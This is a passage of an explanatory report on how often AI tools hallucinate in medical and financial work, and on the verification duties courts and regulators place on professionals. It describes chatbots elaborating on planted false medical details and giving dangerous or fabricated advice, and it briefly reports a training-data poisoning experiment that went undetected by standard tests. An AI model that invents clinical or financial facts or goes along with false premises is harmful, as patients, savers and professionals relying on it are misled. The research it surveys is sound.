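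Will Falk, a consultant who has written a report on AI in Canadian healthcare, objected that the audit described scribes from 2024. He told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the industry had known for years that scribes hallucinated and that they "probably still do". He added that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. The age of the products is a fair reason not to apply the Ontario numbers to current scribes. The Davis results, which appeared in April 2026, have the same weakness because the doctors collected them in July and August 2024.

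Surveys of staff produce still higher figures because they count people who have ever noticed a hallucination. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports an outpatient trial in which 47% of survey respondents had noticed hallucinations. A fifth of that group, or about 9% of all respondents, said the hallucinations were frequent. The invented details included drug allergies, blood pressure and smoking status. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, however, clinicians who audited random notes of their own found that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent. The two results are compatible. If one note in 50 contains an error, errors are infrequent, but most people who use a scribe every day will eventually see one.

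### Misheard words and invented numbers

Some errors arise before the scribe starts to summarise. Speech-recognition models also predict likely words, so they can turn a short silence or background noise into words nobody said. In October 2024, researchers warned that a transcription tool used in hospitals was inventing speech.

Other transcription errors are substitutions. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe at a Dutch-speaking clinic that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. Errors this absurd are fairly safe because nobody would believe them. The scribe made a more dangerous error after a patient described their cancer history, when it added "Advice: continue chemotherapy" to the cardiologist's draft.

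Drug names and numbers are a particular problem because a wrong one often looks as plausible as the right one. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong (2%), and 36 of those were false entries rather than omissions. It recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies, and in one combination product it replaced the prostate drug dutasteride with the bladder drug solifenacin.

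A group of Taiwanese hospitals decided not to let a model write vital signs. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that, during testing, the model sometimes gave an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers told it to use only the information supplied and required nurses to confirm every note, but they still judged the remaining risk unacceptable. The system now displays the measured values directly and uses the model only for narrative text, such as findings from radiology reports. This approach is sensible because copying a number from a database carries no risk of hallucination.

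### Are doctors' own notes more accurate?

Doctors also make mistakes in notes, so AI error rates should be compared with human ones. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions. Notes generated with one of their best prompts averaged 0.1 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions, which they describe as better than human performance. But the two studies used different reviewers, and probably different rules about what counts as an error.

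Their own comparison is more direct. Members of the company's clinical team wrote notes from consultation transcripts, and reviewers checked them by the same method. The clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. The comparison is still an imperfect guide to practice, because doctors normally write notes about patients they have just seen.

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* found that a model's summaries scored lower than physicians' for patients moving from the emergency department to a hospital ward. On a scale of 1 to 5, the physicians' summaries averaged 4.90 for correctness and the model's 4.52. For patient safety, the physicians' averaged 4.50 and the model's 4.06. The physicians' summaries received the top mark for correctness in 91% of ratings, compared with 65% for the model's.

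The two studies used different models and tasks, and an emergency patient's record is presumably harder to summarise than a short mock consultation. They give no good reason to assume that either doctors or AI generally write more accurate notes. A hospital that wants to know which are more accurate in its own records would have to apply the same check to samples of its doctors' notes and its AI scribe's notes.

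### Answers to clinicians

Evaluators have no transcript against which to check an answer to a clinical question, so they have to compare it with guidelines and their own expertise. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* tested five AI systems on 50 cancer scenarios, and the experts who rated the answers did not know which system had written them. Hallucination rates ranged from 3.3% for OpenAI's o1-preview to 10.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

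HalluHard's medical rates were much higher (29% and 49% for two newer models with web search), mainly because it strictly checks the source for each claim. An expert who reads a whole answer and looks for anything that seems invented will flag far less.

The oncology study also shows why a hallucination rate alone is not enough to choose a tool. The experts rated o1-preview's answers as mostly or completely comprehensive in only 36% of cases. A specialised system called HopeAI reached 74%, with a hallucination rate of 5.3%. A doctor might reasonably prefer HopeAI, since an incomplete answer about cancer treatment can also be dangerous.

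Experts do not always agree on what counts as a hallucination. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, only one of four raters reported any hallucinations. GPT-5 had repeatedly suggested a bone-drug dosing schedule that the paper traces to osteoporosis care. Three raters called the suggestion incorrect, and the fourth called it a hallucination. As with the legal tools, a study that counts only outright inventions will report a lower rate for the same answers than one that also counts other errors.

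### Repeating a planted falsehood

Some of the highest hallucination rates in medicine come from tests that include false information in the question. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 patient descriptions, each with one invented detail. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail, and the rates for the six models ranged from 50% to 82%.

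A short caution in the prompt reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. Setting the models' temperature to zero made no significant difference. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, so at zero, a model whose most likely response accepts the false detail will accept it every time.

Members of the same group later ran a similar test on GPT-5. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that it accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, more than GPT-4o. With a caution in the prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%, and it apparently did much better than GPT-4o, whose rate was 23% in the earlier study. Anyone who quotes a rate for GPT-5 should therefore also give the prompt.

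GPT-5 can usually recognise an invented term when the question is about that term and the model is allowed to say it does not know. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested each of 57 models on 200 invented microbe names and let them answer "NA" if they did not know a species. GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the names. The smaller GPT-5-nano rejected 99.5%, while the worst model, Llama 3.2 3B, rejected only 8%. GPT-5's error rate was at most 2.5% here but 65% on the patient descriptions, probably because the tasks differed. The microbe's name was the whole question and the prompt allowed "NA", whereas the invented symptom or test was one detail among many real ones.

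Repeating a false detail planted in a question is a different failure from inventing one in answer to a sound question. When the detail is planted, the model fails to challenge what the user supplied, much as legal research tools sometimes accept a question with a false premise.

The two kinds of rate also have different denominators. A planted-detail rate applies only to questions that contain a falsehood. If one clinical question in a hundred does, a model that accepts 65% of the false details would give a faulty answer for this reason to 0.65% of all questions. Comparing that 65% with the 3% to 10% from the oncology study therefore doesn't show that one model is many times worse.

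False details do reach these tools in practice, though. Doctors mistype, and scribes record the wrong drug. If a scribe invents a diagnosis of diabetes, the next tool that reads the patient's record receives a false detail, as the tools in these experiments did. This one may be harder to detect. A model can detect that "serum neurostatin" does not exist, but diabetes is a common disease, so the word alone would not reveal the error.

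### Bixonimania

False claims in AI answers can also come from published sources. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens, to show her students how false information gets into language models. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed) about it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*.

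The team put many warnings in the papers. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and his university does not exist. The team wrote in the methods section that the entire paper was made up. In the acknowledgements, they thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, Osmanovic Thunström said in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

Chatbots presented the disease as real anyway. When Osmanovic Thunström described red eyelids, they first suggested conjunctivitis or an allergy, and suggested bixonimania only after she ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. When users asked about the condition by name, Microsoft's Copilot described it as fairly rare and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light.

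The preprints also fooled people. An article in a peer-reviewed journal cited one of them and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the models more likely to treat the disease as real. The journal retracted the article in March 2026. After press coverage of the experiment in April, several chatbots began to give correct answers.

The experiment shows that this kind of error can happen, but not how often. The questions led the chatbots towards the answer, and a patient with sore eyes would normally have heard about conjunctivitis first.

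The chatbots' claims about bixonimania are hallucinations under the factual test, because the disease does not exist, but they pass the faithfulness test, because they accurately repeated what a source claimed. A citation checker would find that the preprints existed and supported the answer. Retrieval could make the problem worse by finding the preprints more reliably. A tool that searched only peer-reviewed journals would have avoided the preprints, but until March 2026 it could still have found the article that cited them.

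A small amount of false text may be enough to influence a model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard tests did not change, so the developer would not have detected the problem from those tests.

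### Answers to the public

Doctors can often recognise bad answers that most patients would miss. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people without medical training use a chatbot. They gave each of 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

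The researchers assigned participants at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most relied on an internet search or their own knowledge. The table shows how often the chatbots and their users named at least one relevant condition.

| Stage | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, with the full scenario | 91% to 99%, depending on the model |
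| Chatbot, in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant, in the final answer | Less than 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action, which was right in about 43% of cases. Even with all the facts, the chatbots alone chose the right action in only 56% of cases.

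The table shows two separate losses. The first occurred because people left out important details. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the information the chatbot needed. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later.

The second loss was larger, as many people left the relevant condition out of their final answer even though the chatbot had named it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. A participant who received one good suggestion and one or two poor ones had little basis for choosing between them.

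Some of the chatbots' errors were hallucinations. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Other errors involved bad judgement. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar words. A chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second answer would not count towards a hallucination rate if every statement in it was true.

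The participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or be too frightened to describe them well. OpenAI and other companies have since replaced the models with much stronger ones, which may ask better follow-up questions. But greater medical knowledge alone would probably not have changed the results much, because the chatbots already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenario.

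For the same reason, exam scores are weak evidence that a chatbot is safe for patients. In several of the scenarios, a model scored over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. They did better than the real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. A developer who tests a medical chatbot only on exams or simulated patients could therefore miss the most important problem.

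### Documented harm

Establishing that a hallucination harmed a patient means showing that the AI system produced the false statement and that the statement led to the injury. Few public cases have good evidence for both.

In the best-known case, which doctors reported in 2025, a 60-year-old man arrived at an emergency room with extreme thirst but refused water and claimed that his neighbour was trying to poison him, according to HealthExec's *Healthcare AI today*. He tried to run away from the hospital, and doctors treated him for psychosis. Laboratory tests then pointed to bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common a century ago when sleeping medicines and sedatives contained bromide salts.

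HealthExec attributes the poisoning to medical guidance from a language model. The tests are good evidence of the poisoning, but they cannot show why the man took bromide. The explanation presumably comes from his own account, so the chatbot's role has been reported but not established. It is also unclear whether the chatbot hallucinated. If someone asks what can replace chloride, a chatbot could correctly name bromide as a chemical substitute and still cause harm by answering without checking whether the person intends to eat it.

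There is stronger evidence of an AI error in the case of the London man whose record wrongly listed diabetes, but much less harm. The software's error and a failed human check are both established causes of the false record. The known consequence was an unnecessary invitation to an eye screening, although a false diagnosis could do more damage if a doctor relied on it in an emergency.

More serious claims are still allegations. US state attorneys general have sued OpenAI, saying, among other things, that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice.

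Harm may be more common than the small number of documented cases suggests. A doctor who treats a patient for the effects of bad advice may never learn that it came from a chatbot, and a false entry in a record can influence treatment years later. Researchers also rarely look for harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed risks to patient safety. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* found that only two of 11 studies measured hallucination and none followed the use of a model in actual care.

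## How often do AI tools get financial questions wrong, and what has it cost?

Financial answers are mostly numbers, and a wrong number looks much like a right one. A lawyer can discover that a case is invented by searching for it, but someone checking a tax bill has to redo the calculation. The Finance Buff, a personal finance blog, gave ChatGPT a test case about a retired person's 2026 federal tax. ChatGPT answered $325, while the blog's own calculator gave $1,640.

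The right answer also changes with the date and the country. If a UK bank fails, a compensation scheme refunds each saver up to a limit, which rose from £85,000 to £120,000 on December 1, 2025. *Can AI really find you the best savings deal*, an article by the UK consumer organisation Which?, reports that ChatGPT still gave the old limit afterwards, probably because years of web pages in its training text repeat that figure. The error was fairly safe, since a saver who believed it would at worst spread money over more banks than necessary.

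### Summaries of company reports

In early tests, such as the 2023 FinanceBench questions about company filings mentioned earlier, models had to give particular figures. More recent research examines what models add when nobody has asked for one.

In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) tested the effect of fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on specialised examples. They made two financial versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained one on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, and the other on the same examples plus about 2,500 examples of financial concepts and calculations. Each model then summarised 240 texts, 160 synthetic and 80 from US companies' annual reports.

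Li and Liu sorted invented content into three levels by how hard it is to detect. The table shows the share of summaries that their software flagged at each level.

| Level | Example | Original model | Trained on financial writing | Also trained on concepts and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: a sum with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert-explicit: an amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
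| Covert-implicit: a percentage, or a claim about a trend | "maintained stable debt levels" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

The software flagged even sums that the original model had copied correctly from annual reports, and most of that model's 17.9% at the third level were faithful paraphrases. The most reliable comparison uses the 120 texts that contained no absolute amounts, because any sum of money in their summaries must be invented. The original model invented a sum in 0.8% of these summaries, compared with 96.7% for the version trained on financial writing and 90.0% for the version with the extra training.

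The fine-tuned models had apparently learned what a financial summary usually contains, and they included it even when the source text did not. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of one fine-tuned model's summaries and 80% of the other's, but in none of the original model's. An excerpt from Nvidia's annual report gave 142% growth in data centre revenue but no sums of money. Both fine-tuned models reported revenue of $1.3 billion, one with growth of 13% and the other with 11%.

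Training on calculations made the models better at arithmetic, but it included no examples of when to leave a number out. On texts that did contain amounts, the share of summaries flagged for an invented sum rose from 69.2% to 91.7% with the extra training. Li and Liu attribute this to the type of training rather than the amount, because a version trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone had a lower overall rate (64.6%). But that comparison is weak because, on synthetic texts, the 3,500-example version tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space, which left little room for invented content.

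Li and Liu also warn that strict metrics, which detect only sums with a currency, understate the risk. Such a metric would miss a false claim that debt was stable, which an investor could act on. But their results do not demonstrate this problem, since the strict metric already flagged most of the fine-tuned models' summaries. The problem would matter more for a model that rarely invents revenue figures but sometimes misdescribes a trend.

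These rates come from one small, old model and a modest amount of training data, so they are a poor guide to commercial products. They are still a good reason for any firm that fine-tunes its own model to test it on texts without figures.

Larger models added unsupported statements far less often in DDR-Bench, a test of open-ended data analysis. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hunt Instead of Wait*, gave models a database and let them decide what to investigate. One of the three databases held financial tables from the annual reports of 100 US companies. The researchers checked a sample of findings for true statements that the model could not have derived from the data. On the company data, these made up 5.0% of findings for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.0% for Qwen3-Next and none for GPT-5.2.

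Typically, a model attributed a change in the accounts to a real event, such as an acquisition, that did not appear in the tables. The written part of the annual report may well have mentioned the event, but the model did not have that part and presumably drew on its training. Such a statement can still mislead an analyst, because a real acquisition may not be the reason revenue rose.

The DDR-Bench percentages leave out false statements, so they are not overall error rates. In a separate review of 206 failures, the researchers found that models sometimes mistook a falling trend for a rising one. The samples were also small. The 1,850 findings covered ten models and three databases, or about 62 per combination, so Gemini's 2.6% may represent only one or two findings.

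### Money questions from the public

In September 2025, Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. Its experts marked 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included warning people to seek professional advice. In 2026, Which? ran a similar test on the free versions of five tools, using 15 personal finance questions.

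| Tool | 2025 overall score, four subjects | 2026 overall score, money only | 2026 accuracy score, money only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | Not tested | Not tested |

The scores are average marks, not shares of correct answers. Gemini's 67% for accuracy means its answers earned about 13 of the 20 available marks. Perplexity fell from first place to joint last, but the questions were different, so the drop does not show that it got worse.

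One of the 2025 questions deliberately misstated the annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, asking how to invest £25,000 when the allowance was £20,000. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. When asked about tax refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to the free government service but also to companies notorious for high fees. Because the companies are real, this was bad advice rather than hallucination.

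In the 2026 test, ChatGPT listed a savings product that did not exist. Other answers were out of date. Copilot and Google AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT referred people with a lost pension to a service that had closed.

Several tools also gave American answers if the question did not mention the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini told users that travel insurers look back 60 to 180 days for existing medical conditions. UK insurers generally want to know about at least the past two to five years, so a traveller who relied on the American figure could fail to declare an illness and end up without cover.

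Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI reported different results in its own tests with search turned on. Fifteen questions are too few to rank tools that are a few points apart, but the test does show that all five tools made mistakes on questions people commonly ask.

### Tax returns

Tax returns are easier to mark than general money advice because an expert can work out the right result. In 2024, a Washington Post reporter tested the chatbots built into two tax programs, and TurboTax's chatbot got more than half the questions wrong, according to Futurism's *Taxation Without Representation*. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), leading models correctly calculated fewer than a third of 51 fairly simple US returns, even when given all the necessary information. They used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged eligibility.

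In early 2026, The New York Times tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on eight fictional tax cases. The chatbots got the refund or the amount owed wrong by more than $2,000 on average, according to *A word to the wise* (2026), The Star's reprint of the article. They did better when the testers sorted the taxpayer's information by official form and uploaded the forms. Most people would find that hard to do, which is why ordinary tax software has users answer questions about their lives and then fills in the forms for them.

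The newest models have improved considerably. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University, gave nine models 55 fictional cases for the 2025 tax year. Each case leaves out some facts, and the model has to ask a simulated taxpayer for them instead of making them up. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final result in 81.8% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest share of returns with every checked field correct, at 64.0%.

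Fable therefore completed at most 64.0% of returns without any error, so at least 17.8% had the right final result but an error somewhere else. Checking only the final amount would miss these errors, which may be harmless or may cause trouble later if another return depends on the same entry.

Company tax questions require a researched memo rather than a single figure. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, updated in September 2026, has 193 questions, mostly on US corporate tax, and an AI judge marks the answers against experts' requirements. Claude Fable 5.1 had the top score, 77.6%, but met every requirement on only 49.2% of questions. About half of its answers were therefore incomplete or wrong. Many of the failures were omissions rather than hallucinations. Calculation was the easiest category for nearly every model, unlike in TaxCalcBench, where models made arithmetic errors.

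The scoring is lenient about fabricated citations. Vals AI uses this formula:

task score = rubric score × (0.7 + 0.3 × citation quality)

The rubric score measures how well the answer meets the experts' requirements, and citation quality is the share of cited sources that are real, authoritative documents. An answer that met every requirement but cited only invented sources would still score 70%. Citing a real, authoritative document that did not support the answer would not lower the citation quality score. A tax adviser who intends to rely on the citations needs a stricter check.

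Chatbots also answer exam questions better than questions about a person's own circumstances, as they do in medicine. Woock's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* describes a test in which three people each asked three chatbots the same seven questions, producing 63 transcripts. The chatbots were almost perfect on the three questions from a practice exam for tax preparers. They made more mistakes on the four open-ended questions about invented taxpayers, sometimes getting the standard deduction wrong by nearly $3,000 or telling people to file in the wrong state.

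The chatbots also offered a tax credit for a new electric car after the credit had ended, and wrongly denied a deduction for overtime pay. Congress had changed both rules in 2025, so the chatbots were probably repeating older text. The test used the chatbots' default versions, and more capable versions might have done better.

### Deloitte's refund

The best-documented cost of AI errors in this area is a refund for a consultancy report, not a loss from investment advice. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review an IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte issued its final report in July 2025, and on August 22 the Australian Financial Review asked the firm about four academic sources that appeared to be wrong.

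In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) confirmed that generative AI had caused the errors. DEWR had agreed to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code, but the false references came from a different use. At the end of the project, staff gave AI tools a source list and told them to complete draft citations in the required style. This was risky because a model can invent a plausible title or page number to fill a gap in a citation. The staff had been trained to check AI output, but their review caught only some of the errors.

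The September letter described this review as in line with the firm's policies, but in an October apology to DEWR, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of the A$440,000 contract, or 22%, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), which attributes the figure to Finance Department testimony in the Senate. The release also reports that the department learned of the errors from the media, and that DEWR stood by the report's findings. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), published in September, replaced the original and corrected its references and footnotes. The refund does not measure any damage the false references did.

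### Losses to individuals

None of these tests followed real people, so they cannot show how much money anyone has lost. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) estimates what errors on 100 test cases would cost if someone filed the returns. It counts any tax overpaid, plus the US penalty for a substantial understatement of tax. The penalty is 20% of the shortfall and applies if the shortfall exceeds the greater of $5,000 or 10% of the tax owed.

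Suppose someone owes $30,000 in tax. If a chatbot calculates $22,000, the $8,000 shortfall brings a penalty of $1,600 on top of the unpaid tax. If it calculates $28,000, the shortfall is too small for this penalty, and the person owes the unpaid $2,000 with interest. If it calculates $32,000, the person overpays by $2,000 and loses that money unless someone notices in time to amend the return. A company that promised to cover such losses would have to charge at least the average loss per return to break even.

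Very few losses from AI financial errors are on public record. There seems to be no collection of these errors comparable to Charlotin's database of court decisions. A dispute can become public if it reaches a tribunal, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* did over an airline chatbot's wrong answer about fares, but most people would not pursue a small loss that far.

The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that losses are rare, because many people use these tools for money matters. In the 2025 Which? survey, 17% of respondents relied on AI for financial advice. *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* (Shibu, 2026) reports an Adobe survey in which 26% of US workers planned to use AI to help with their taxes in 2026, up from 11% a year earlier.

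However, many wrong answers never cost anyone money. Woock expects tax software or an accountant to catch most of a chatbot's errors before someone files a return. Long-term tax planning has no such safeguard. People may not discover bad advice for years, and by then they may be unable to undo its effects. Someone who overpaid tax or missed a better savings rate may never find out.

Even people who discover a loss may have nowhere to report it. Regulated financial firms have to supervise the advice they give, and client complaints about them leave a record. People who use general chatbots in the UK have no equivalent way to complain. A review for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, considered whether consumers could get compensation from AI companies for inaccurate advice, but Which? reports that they cannot yet.

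## What must professionals check before relying on an AI answer, and does checking work?

Lawyers, doctors and financial firms were already responsible for the accuracy of their work, and regulators have mostly applied those duties to AI. The duties differ in who must check, how closely, and whether an honest mistake is an excuse. In 2026, several American courts and California's legislature went further and specified what a lawyer must check.

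### What a signature on a court filing certifies

In US federal courts, the basic duty to check comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which does not mention AI. Anyone who signs or files a paper certifies, among other things, that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. They certify this only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but only after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who never looked up a case therefore can't excuse a false citation by saying they thought it was real.

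Rule 11 also covers people without lawyers. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI, lists a November 2025 decision in which a federal judge in Colorado found that self-represented plaintiffs had violated the rule with invented citations, even though they argued that they had acted in good faith.

Rule 11 gives people some time to correct mistakes. An opponent who wants sanctions must send the request to the other side at least 21 days before filing it, and cannot file it if the other side withdraws the faulty paper in that time. A judge who raises the matter without a request does not have to wait. A law firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations.

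The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) applies lawyers' general ethical duties to generative AI. It is advisory, because each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if they have already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller sample and found them accurate. Before submitting a court filing, however, lawyers must review the analysis and citations and correct any errors, including a failure to mention a controlling case.

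The leading English ruling is *Ayinde v Haringey*, which the High Court decided in June 2025 together with a second case. In the second, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases of legislation and judgments, before using them. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they would if they relied on a trainee's research. The judges also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure compliance, because guidance alone had not been enough.

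### Rules that name the task

Florida has the clearest new rule. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) changed the state's signature rule so that anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The change took effect on June 15, 2026 and applies to lawyers and self-represented people, whether or not they used AI. Possible sanctions include a reprimand, costs and dismissal of the case.

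Florida's wording is stricter than Rule 11 in one respect, because the signer's promise about authorities is unqualified. Only the promise about the document's grounds is limited to "the best of" the signer's knowledge. Under a literal reading, even an honest mistake about an authority breaks the rule, but the court must hear the signer before punishing them and can choose not to.

The wording may also be too narrow. "Accurately cited" could mean only that the name, volume and page are right, or also that the filing describes the case correctly. On the narrow reading, a real case cited for a point it does not support would satisfy the new clause. Such citations appear in 42% of the matters in Charlotin's database.

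The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) proposes broader wording. Anyone signing a filing would represent that they had verified its accuracy, including that its "legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". A comment adds that the rule does not govern disputes about how to interpret a real authority, so lawyers could still argue for a generous reading of a case. Before striking a filing or dismissing a case, judges would have to try lesser sanctions or explain why those would not be enough.

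The Supreme Court of Texas expected the amendments to take effect on October 1, 2026, but it is unclear whether they did. The court's *Rules Advisories*, a list of its orders, showed no final approval as of early September, and Demir still described the rule as a proposal in October.

California has a statute and a separate proposal from its bar. The State Bar's ethics committee first drafted a comment that would have made lawyers verify "any output" of a technology they used for a client, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). Taken literally, that would have included a list of ideas the lawyer had already rejected. The committee narrowed the draft after public comments. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would require lawyers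 to use professional judgement about AI output in general and to verify the authorities they cite to courts, clients or other parties. When citing authorities to a court, they would have to make sure that none is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context.

The second comment period closed on August 6, and the State Bar had not adopted the changes when Demir wrote in October. Adoption may not change much if, as Indisputably's *California’s Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations* argues, the proposed comments only make explicit what the existing rules already imply.

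The statute, SB 574, has more force. It became law on September 30 (CalMatters, *SB 574*, 2026). From January 1, 2027, California lawyers must take reasonable steps to verify AI output and may not file a paper containing citations they have not personally verified (Carolino, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight, which Carolino quotes, reads the citation rule as covering every citation, including those from a junior colleague or an earlier brief.

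Other courts let someone other than the filer do the checking. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, which applies to one judge's cases, accepts a review of AI-drafted text by the filer "or another human". Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that a federal appeals court in Denver will require lawyers and self-represented people to certify human verification of all authorities and quotations from the start of 2027. If they don't comply, the court can treat the affected argument as waived or dismiss the appeal. Connecticut's state judges require filers to verify AI-produced evidence as well as citations, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

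### Doctors who sign AI-written notes

Medicine has no close equivalent of Rule 11. A patient harmed by a false entry in a medical note would normally have to sue for negligence and show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably careful doctor and that this caused the injury. The standard is the same whether the doctor, a secretary or a program drafted the note.

A draft from the Davis pilot told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain. If a doctor signed such a note without reading it and the patient took the aspirin and bled, a court would ask whether a careful doctor would have caught the instruction. A false entry that nobody acts on causes no injury, so it supports no negligence claim, though the doctor may still have broken a professional duty to keep accurate records.

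In England, doctors can defend themselves by showing that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did, provided the practice stands up to logical analysis. If many doctors come to sign AI notes after a quick glance, a defendant could argue that this has become accepted practice, and the patient could reply that it is illogical to skim a text from a program known to invent details. The patient's argument seems stronger, but courts have had little chance to consider either.

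Regulators have mostly confirmed that the clinician remains responsible. The US Federation of State Medical Boards took that position in 2024. In its April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England expects clinicians to check and correct the output before acting on it. It also warns NHS organisations that they may be liable for claims, and describes the case law as limited.

Since September 2025, Texas law has required practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to review the records it creates to the standard that the state medical board sets for medical records. The law is less specific than the citation rules for lawyers, such as Florida's requirement that every authority exist, because it does not list the statements a doctor must compare with the consultation.

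Hospitals also have duties, since no single doctor can see how often an AI scribe fails across a thousand notes. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance recommending that hospitals monitor the quality of AI tools after installing them and report safety events.

### Financial firms and their supervisors

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, said in Regulatory Notice 24-09 in June 2024 that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. The two rules that matter most for false statements are Rule 3110, which requires a firm to run a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance, and Rule 2210, which bans false or misleading statements in communications with the public. The content standards are the same whether a person or a program wrote the text.

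A qualified supervisor generally has to approve a written message before a firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Messages to 25 or fewer count as correspondence, which the firm can review afterwards based on risk.

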